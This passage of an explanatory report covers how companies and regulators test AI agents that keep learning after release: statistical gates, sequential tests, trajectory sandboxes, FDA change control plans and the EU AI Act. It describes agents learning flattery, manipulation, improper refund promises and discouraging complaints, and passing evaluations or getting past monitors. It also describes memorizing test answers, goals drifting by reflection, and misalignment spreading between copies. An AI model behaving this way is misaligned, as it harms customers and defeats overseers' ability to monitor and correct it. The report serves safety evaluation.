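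In 30 repetitions with an allowed error rate of 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. The guarantee covers only harm that the cost model detects, and it holds only if users keep asking the same kinds of questions. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful requests could become more common, or users could rephrase them to avoid detection.

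Refund conversations are also harder to test, because the customer's next message depends on what the agent has just said. The shop would need simulated customers, like those in Keeta's release test, or an A/B test with real ones.

### How many ratings it takes to confirm a small gain

Real customers provide the most direct evidence, but small improvements take a lot of it. Keeta's 1.73-point lead over GPT-5.4 in customer satisfaction, for example, could easily be chance. Suppose that 80% of customers are satisfied with the old version. The rule of thumb used for Cursor's A/B test rounds a formula that allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and gives an 80% chance of detecting a true one. By the full formula, the number of ratings that Keeta needs for each version is

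$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\; p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{15.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.0173^2} \approx 8{,}400.$$

If one customer in twenty leaves a rating, the test needs about 168,000 conversations with each version. Detecting a gain half as large would take four times as many. If the people who leave ratings differ from those who don't, more ratings make the result more precise but not more representative.

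### How mistakes add up over many releases

Now suppose a company releases a version every five hours and each release has an independent 1% chance of being bad. That could happen if a fifth of all candidates are bad and the release gate misses 5% of those. A week contains 33.6 five-hour periods, so the chance of at least one bad release in a week is

$$1 - 0.99^{33.6} \approx 29\%.$$

Over a 30-day month, it is about 76%. In practice the mistakes might not be independent, because a faulty reward could spoil many updates in a row. That would mean fewer bad weeks, but several bad releases in each.

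Thomas and colleagues originally put the chance of ever approving a bad policy at no more than twice the error rate of a single test, however many rounds there were. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to $k\delta$, where $k$ is the number of rounds and $\delta$ is the error rate of each test. With an error rate of 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

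#### Tests that allow repeated looks

If the shop checks its ratings every hour and stops as soon as the new version seems significantly better, it is more likely to mistake random variation for an improvement than if it checked only once. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a sequential test, which stays valid however often someone checks the results.

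The test works like a series of bets. Suppose staff start with an imaginary stake of 1 and compare two versions on the same requests. Each time only one version is right, they bet a fifth of their money that it is the new one. Their money is multiplied by 1.2 if they win and by 0.8 if they lose. If the versions are equally good, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it will ever reach 20 is at most 5%. Staff can therefore declare an improvement whenever it reaches 20. If the new version wins 70% of these comparisons, the money typically reaches 20 after about 50 of them.

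Zhou and colleagues' full method lets testers conclude that an update improved the model, made it worse or changed it too little to matter. An AI judge helps choose which answers people should label, but it can't replace human labels, because a judge that shares the reward's biases may overstate an update's benefit.

Sequential tests also save money when an agent proposes several new versions at once. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares all the candidates with the current version on tasks in a random order, and stops once the results are clear. On six recorded runs in which a model repeatedly rewrote its own system prompt, the method needed an average of 19.4% of the possible test results and made no wrong decisions. Its guarantee covers performance on a fixed set of tasks, so a prompt that does well on those tasks could still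 do badly elsewhere.

#### One error allowance for the agent's lifetime

A company can also limit the total risk by making each test stricter than the last. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, do this for agents that analyse data. In simplified form, if the total allowance is $\delta$, update number $r$ receives

$$\delta_r = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 r^2}.$$

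These amounts never add up to more than $\delta$, even if the updates go on forever. If $\delta$ is 0.5%, the first update gets about 0.3% and the hundredth about 0.00003%. Later updates need moderately more testing. By the researchers' formula, the hundredth needs about 2.4 times as many simulated tests as the first for the same margin of safety.

One of their agents decided whether two drug products deliver the same dose, and the other decided whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates to each agent, and the researchers repeated the process 20 times. When a claim was false, the agent was supposed to make it at most 5% of the time. This rate reached 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3% for the shopping agent without validation, but stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4% with it. The validated agents kept most of their ability to detect true effects.

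Sun and colleagues could simulate fresh data for every test and knew the right answer each time. A company that reuses one test set has less protection. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent passes the test perfectly by memorizing the right decision for every stored case, but makes a false claim about everything else.

#### Comparing with a fixed version

Small losses can also add up even when every test works as intended. Suppose the shop's gate lets an update score up to 1 point below the current version, because smaller differences are too hard to measure. After twenty updates, the agent could be 20 points worse than the original without ever failing a test. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls this "bio-creep", a term from drug testing.

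If the shop compares every candidate with the first approved version instead, the total loss can't exceed 1 point unless the tests are in error. But this rule doesn't protect later gains. If the tenth version is 8 points better than the first, the eleventh could lose 9 points and still pass. The shop would need to compare each candidate with both the first version and the best one since.

In Feng and colleagues' simulations, creep was common under simple approval rules. Rules that also limited errors across the whole series of updates controlled creep and still approved most of the useful updates. These simulations assumed that the patient population didn't change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such limits hold only while the data come from the same source. So when the shop changes its refund period, it has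 to test the reference version again under the new rules.

### Trajectory evaluation: testing many possible futures

All of these methods require someone to choose in advance what to measure. A test of refund accuracy won't reveal that the agent has started to talk customers out of complaining. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose to look for such changes by studying the trajectory a learning agent may follow.

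An agent that keeps learning may answer the same question differently next month, because its answer depends on its weights, its memories and what has happened to it. Evaluators can't easily interpret all of these directly, so they would instead measure the agent's behavioural profile, which covers what it can do and what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses a request or tells the truth. They would then ask which profiles an agent could develop, how likely each one is, and which one a particular agent is moving towards.

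A sandbox would help to answer the first two questions by producing possible histories. For the refund agent, it might work as follows:

1. The shop makes 300 copies of the agent, each with the same reward, memory and training process as the real one.
2. A hundred copies deal with ordinary customers, a hundred with a holiday rush and many late parcels, and a hundred with people who keep claiming refunds they aren't owed. The simulated customers react to what the agent tells them, so its behaviour affects what it learns next.
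3. Each copy goes through 20 updates.
4. After every fifth update, software pauses the learning and gives all the copies the same tests. These cover honesty, privacy and harmful requests as well as refunds.
5. Staff read conversations from the copies that have changed most.

Suppose 12 of the copies in the holiday rush learn to discourage complaints. The shop now knows about a fault that its reward and usual tests would have missed, and knows which conditions bring it out.

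The other tool, a predictive monitor, learns from the sandbox histories to forecast an agent's future profile based on its present state and the requests it is likely to receive. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want it to report each forecast's uncertainty and warn staff when the agent becomes harder to predict.

In the earlier example, training on thumbs-up ratings raised the agent's probability of immediately promising a refund from 50% to 65% over five updates. No single update added more than about 3 points, so a gate that allows a rise of 4 points per update would pass them all. A monitor trained on similar histories could forecast the further rise early enough for staff to correct the reward. Comparing each update with the first version would catch this particular fault even sooner, at the second update, but only if the shop already measured how often the agent made such promises.

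The proposal remains largely untested. Pacchiardi and colleagues give an example of a working monitor, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes within a conversation. Forecasting the behaviour of an agent whose weights change over months is much harder.

### Why the forecasts may fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that could make their proposal fail. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in long-range weather forecasting. If two copies of the refund agent differ by 0.1% on some measure and the gap doubles with every update, it reaches about 100% after ten updates. Measuring the starting point twice as precisely would extend the forecast by only one update.

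The other obstacle is that an agent may have several stable patterns of behaviour, called attractors. An agent that usually checks orders may attract patient customers who reward checking, which strengthens the habit. Promising money may strengthen itself in the same way, by attracting people who reward promises. If every history in the sandbox starts near the careful pattern, evaluators may never discover the other one, but an attacker could look for a series of requests that pushes the agent into it.

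One pair of diverging histories demonstrates chaos, and one bad outcome reveals another stable pattern, but no number of good histories can rule either out. Even without these complications, if none of the 300 copies went wrong, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. A company that gave 10,000 clients their own learning agent might then have as many as 100 failures.

A steady record can mislead, as it could have with Shao's simulated service agent, whose safety collapsed after one highly rated refund. The stable rounds before that refund would have provided little evidence of the coming collapse, although the experiment doesn't establish that the agent was chaotic.

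Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it an open empirical question how often these obstacles arise. They suggest building agents that are easier to predict, for example by using update rules that bring agents with different histories closer together over time. Developers can also limit how much experience an agent accumulates, so that it never learns beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable. A circuit breaker could pause learning or restore an earlier version when the monitor can no longer track the agent.

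The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) suggests a related rule, that a deployed agent must be evaluated again once it moves more than a set distance from the version evaluators tested. In its example, a coding assistant learns from user satisfaction. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, even without an attacker. Frequent testing could also teach an agent to pass evaluations, because the tests may become part of what it learns from. Nobody has yet developed a reliable way to measure the distance between two versions for this purpose.

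### How an agent's goals could change after release

Developers usually do safety training shortly before release, so no later training undoes it. An agent that keeps learning from its work after release loses this protection. The new training might change its goals as well as its habits in three ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The training itself could change an agent's habits or goals. A developer can remove training tasks that encourage dishonesty, but has less control over what a workplace rewards. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time, and an agent rewarded for closing complaints may learn to wear customers down. In experiments, chatbots learned to manipulate susceptible users, and real users' ratings probably helped make ChatGPT flattering. Most of these changes are better described as habits than as goals. Anthropic's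 experimental reward seeker came closer to acquiring a goal, but it seemed to pursue only a high score on the task at hand.

Reflection might also change an agent's goals. To plan well, an agent has to ask whether its smaller aims are worth pursuing, and it might start asking the same about its main instructions. The refund agent could start with one rule to follow the refund policy and another to be kind to upset customers. It might decide that both exist to keep customers happy, and then see the policy as an obstacle. If it saved this conclusion in memory, it would carry the conclusion into later conversations. The argument is based on an analogy with how people revise their values, not on a documented case in a deployed product, and researchers disagree about whether agents will question their main goals at all.

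Finally, goals could spread between copies of an agent that share a memory or a set of weights. The goal of lasting influence might spread more readily than others, because a copy that had it would have a reason to pass it on. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* gives a real example of a trait spreading after release. For a period, the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, and this trait spread through public posts without any shared memory or change to the weights. Redwood Research considers spread after release the most plausible way for an AI to become consistently hostile to its developer in the near future, but judged this quite unlikely at the time because models were still poor at stealth and long-term planning. The newest OpenAI model the paper discusses is GPT-5.5, so that judgment may be out of date.

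These changes would be hard to find before release. An evaluator could fill an agent's memory with invented events, but it is difficult to fake months of connected experience, in which a complaint leads to a decision and the decision has consequences. Monitoring after release can also fail, because an agent that learns from a monitor's scores may learn to get past the monitor. One precaution is to exclude from training any action that the monitor rejects.

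Learning after release could also make an agent safer. Staff can read and correct memories in ordinary language, just as they can with edits to a prompt. But text files are easier to copy than weights, so harmful instructions could spread more easily. Companies could also correct faults sooner, and Keeta's falling bad-case rate offers limited evidence of this. It is unknown whether a company could restore an agent's honesty as quickly as it corrects the agent's customer-service mistakes. An agent that remembers its past work might also explain it better, if the agent is honest.

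### Choosing between the proposals

| | Statistical test of an update | Trajectory evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A chosen measure, for the next release | Many kinds of behaviour, over many updates |
| What staff get | A decision with a known limit on the chance of error | A range of possible outcomes, and a forecast |
| What can make it wrong | An unsuitable measure, or customers and rules that change | Unrealistic simulated customers, missing histories, or chaos |
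| Evidence so far | Proofs, simulations and benchmark experiments | A reasoned proposal, with forecasts so far within single conversations |

The shop could use both proposals together. If some copies discourage complaints in the sandbox, staff can add a test for that behaviour to the release gate. Every later candidate then has to pass the test, with a fixed version for comparison and a limit on the total risk of error. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar combination for deployed models. It treats a model's behaviour as a connected history and uses statistical alarms to detect sudden changes, such as a change in how often the model refuses requests.

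Trajectory evaluation is particularly relevant to companies like Lyft that approve a learning method and let software make the individual updates. The sandbox tests the reward, data filters and limits that all the updates share. Staff have to repeat the test whenever one of these changes. AutoRL's agents repeatedly changed the training recipe during a run, so a forecast based on the old recipe could be out of date before staff read it.

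## US medical-device rules and the EU AI Act: approving changes in advance

Lyft approved a learning rule and its limits, then let software make the individual updates. US medical-device law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do something similar. A manufacturer can describe future changes when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The EU AI Act has a comparable exception for high-risk AI systems that keep learning.

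Most coding and customer-service agents fall outside the medical rules. The FDA regulates software with a medical purpose, and software doesn't become a medical device merely because it includes AI, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains. Many of these agents probably fall outside the EU's high-risk class too. But a company that wants to automate its updates must still decide, as these regulators do, how much it can approve before knowing what the system will learn.

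### The three parts of a change control plan

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception, § 360e–4 of the U.S. Code, for changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan" the FDA has authorized. The device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes.

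The FDA describes what a plan should contain in nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition, the FDA's August 2025 version, keeps the same three parts. The 2024 text describes them in detail:

- The Description of Modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, the performance the changed device should reach and how often to expect updates. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
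- The Modification Protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and doesn't release the change.
- The Impact Assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

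Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting input from more kinds of equipment, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. The device's intended use must stay the same.

The FDA expects manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. The shop would need both comparisons to stop small losses from adding up. The statute also limits how far small changes can add up from one product to the next. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. The manufacturer must compare its new device with the version of the existing one that the FDA originally authorized, before any changes under the plan. A changed version can be used for this comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

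If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and can seize it.

### An alarm that retrains within limits

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors the heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the software to reduce false alarms. Under the manufacturer's plan, the retrained version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original's.

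The FDA leaves the numbers open. Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points, and the manufacturer tests both versions on 1,000 new episodes:

1. The original detects 900 episodes and the retrained version 895, so measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 89.5%.
2. The two versions disagree on 59 episodes. Only the original detects 32 of these, and only the retrained version detects the other 27.
3. From these figures, the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from −2.0 to +1.0 points.
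4. The whole interval is above −3, so the retrained version passes on sensitivity. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release it, update the labelling and tell users.

With 200 episodes and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −3.9 to +2.9. The measured loss would still be half a point, but the manufacturer could not release the update because it could not rule out a loss of more than 3 points.

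In a second version of the FDA's example, retraining doesn't change the software's sensitivity or false alarm rate, but it has the unplanned effect of letting the software predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, which requires a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

Other hypothetical devices in the guidance show where the limits fall:

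| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Using thermal images, or giving results directly to patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes, or working with more X-ray machines | Looking for collapsed lungs as well |
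| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | Making the same change but testing it against a different reference standard |

The ventilator manufacturer planned its change but could not follow its own protocol. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), summarizing the August 2025 guidance, also stress that a plan covers changes only if the manufacturer implements them exactly as authorized.

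Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has such a plan. Its model is "locked", meaning it doesn't change during use. When its developers retrained it, the new version had to reach the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. No patient could appear in both the training and test data. The developers also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the previous one for particular subgroups of patients, because an overall average could hide worse results in a subgroup.

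### Automatic updates and local versions

The FDA accepts plans for updates that software makes automatically, which it also calls "continuous learning". The manufacturer has to state which changes are automatic and which are manual. A change is manual if, at any step, a person provides input, reviews the result or makes a decision. Keeta's updates would count as manual because a person approves them before release.

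The FDA considers automatic updates more complex than manual ones. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on what these updates can change, and recommends discussing them with its reviewers before applying. A plan does not give a device blanket permission to learn on its own (*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*).

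A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals. The manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify a difference, and the labelling should describe the version each site uses. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the software for particular sites, checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes, and releases the update only where it applies.

Local versions are harder to test because each site has fewer patients. In the alarm example, confirming that a half-point loss is within the 3-point margin takes about 360 episodes. A hospital with 200 episodes a year would need almost two years to collect them. Pooling data from several hospitals would be faster, but it could hide a fault that affects only one of them.

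### Few devices have plans

Most manufacturers have not used this option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a change control plan. Dabek's team say this may be a missed opportunity to improve devices, and that the barriers to adoption are still unidentified.

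The team found information on planned changes, protocol, impact and user notification in FDA databases for 72% of the plans. Some of the missing information may exist but not be public.

These figures don't show how many of the 43 devices update automatically, and there appears to be no public record of an authorized device that learns continuously while in use. So the FDA's willingness to consider such devices doesn't show that the approach works with patients.

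### How the EU AI Act treats systems that keep learning

Apart from its bans, the EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 6 defines two main groups of these systems. The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, including many medical devices. The second is AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits.

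These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Annex III doesn't list writing code or answering customers' questions, so an agent that only does this work is unlikely to be high-risk. Classification depends on how the agent is used, so the shop's refund agent could become high-risk if the shop also had it decide which customers can buy on credit. Annex III also covers software that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A ride-hailing matcher like Lyft's might avoid this category if it assigns values to places and times, but a matcher that ranked drivers by their past conduct might not. Other duties can still apply to agents outside the high-risk class, such as the Article 50 requirement that customers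 generally be made aware they are talking to an AI system.

#### When an update needs a new assessment

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

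Article 43(4) adds an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined the change at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

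Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and updates itself every month. The company could specify the data the software will learn from, a minimum accuracy and a maximum difference in error rates between men and women. Monthly updates within those limits could then qualify for the exception. If the company began to use the software to decide which employees to dismiss, this new purpose would require a new assessment.

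*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider needs, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical-device regulation. A medical manufacturer therefore has to work out how the two sets of rules on changes fit together. The article describes the FDA's plans as the most developed model outside the EU.

#### The duty to limit feedback loops

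Article 15(4) also requires developers to design high-risk learning systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs distort what the system later learns from. Developers must also deal with any feedback loops that remain.

The applicant-ranking software shows how such a loop can arise. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 20 of whom would do the job well. The software starts with a bias and selects 40 people from group A for interview but only 10 from group B. On average, the interviews identify 8 good candidates in group A and 2 in group B. If the software treats everyone else as unsuitable, it estimates that 8% of group A and 2% of group B are good candidates, when the true figure for both is 20%. It then selects even fewer people from group B, and the next round of data seems to confirm the bias.

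The developer could train only on interviewed applicants and have the company interview some applicants at random. Both groups would then show a success rate of about 20%.

Article 15(4) deals with bias that reinforces itself. It is less clear that the article would fix a reward that was wrong from the start, such as the shop's count of thumbs-up ratings.

### What each regime asks a developer to predict

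| | US change control plan | EU exception for learning systems |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer describes | Specific changes, with the data, training method, tests and pass marks for each | Changes to the system and its performance, and the measures that will keep it compliant |
| Guidance on detail | Detailed FDA recommendations | No set level of detail in the Act |
| Who assesses the plan | The FDA | The provider itself for most uses in Annex III; an outside body for high-risk medical devices |
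| When a change outside the plan needs a new review | It could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | It affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |

Under both regimes, the developer forecasts how the system will perform and what could go wrong, but doesn't have to predict individual weights. The biggest practical difference is who judges the forecast. An FDA reviewer can reject a vague plan before the device goes on sale, but under Article 43(2) the provider of hiring software assesses its own plan. That provider could be tempted to describe its planned changes so broadly that almost any update would fit.

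### Can a plan cover an RL update with unknown effects?

There is a good case that a plan approved in advance can't cover RL updates. The FDA wants planned changes to be specific, and an RL update can change behaviour that nobody thought to describe. No plan written beforehand would have listed ChatGPT's goblins or Composer's excess questions, and an impact assessment can't cover a risk that nobody has imagined.

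But the alarm manufacturer doesn't know how retraining will change its model's weights either. It fixes the data, the training method and the pass marks, and rejects any version that fails. A developer can do the same for RL. The shop could voluntarily adopt a plan like this for its refund agent:

- Data: train only on conversations from the past 30 days, after removing personal details.
- Reward: use a program that checks refunds against the business rules, and give the training software no permission to edit it.
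- Performance: release a version only if its refund decisions are at most 1 point less accurate than those of the first version and the best version since.
- Rollback: restore the previous version if the agent makes improper promises in more than 2% of conversations.

The shop can set all these limits without predicting the agent's weights. The limits would also stop the agent from learning to promise everyone refunds. However, they would miss any behaviour they don't measure, such as discouraging complaints. Forecasts of behavioural change might reveal such gaps.

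The reply is therefore strongest for systems with few possible actions. The alarm can only sound or stay silent, so measuring its sensitivity and false alarms covers most of what can go wrong. A language-model agent can fail in many more ways, and a plan protects customers only from failures its tests can detect. One solution is to restrict what the model controls. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA took this approach when it cleared UpDoc, a clinician-supervised device, in December 2025. A language model handles UpDoc's conversation, but a fixed protocol operates underneath, so training could change how the device talks without changing the protocol.

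A plan for RL would also have to specify the reward, because changing the reward changes the training method. A medical manufacturer that changed its reward, as Cursor did with Composer, would probably need a new submission unless its plan already described the new reward and how to test it. AutoRL's frequent changes to the training recipe would be even harder to cover in a plan.

Frequent updates would also use up test data. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will avoid learning too much about a test set they reuse. If the alarm's manufacturer released a version every five hours and tested each on 360 new episodes, it would need about 52,000 episodes a month. It could reuse some episodes with suitable statistical corrections, but it would probably have to update less often.

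#### Relying more on monitoring after release

The FDA is considering a different balance for devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks for comments and does not change policy. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorized, reports that the paper proposes testing devices in ten areas. The tests would go beyond accuracy and include whether a device recognizes emergencies, stays within its permitted role, and stops for human approval before irreversible actions. A manufacturer could repeat them after a change, possibly under a change control plan.

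The paper also raises the problem of changes that the manufacturer did not make. If a device uses a rented model, the developer may update the model, which may change how the device behaves. A manufacturer can't keep to its plan unless it knows about such changes, so it needs a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees notice of updates.

Finally, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and manufacturers could repeat the original tests at intervals. Innolitics supports this trade-off because tests before release examine only one version, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. However, some patients may experience a failure before anyone corrects it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that generative AI may change continuously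 or drift without a distinct modification, whereas current quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes the design. She also doubts that the FDA will readily accept the trade-off, because in her experience it has been reluctant to let later monitoring make up for weaker evidence before release.
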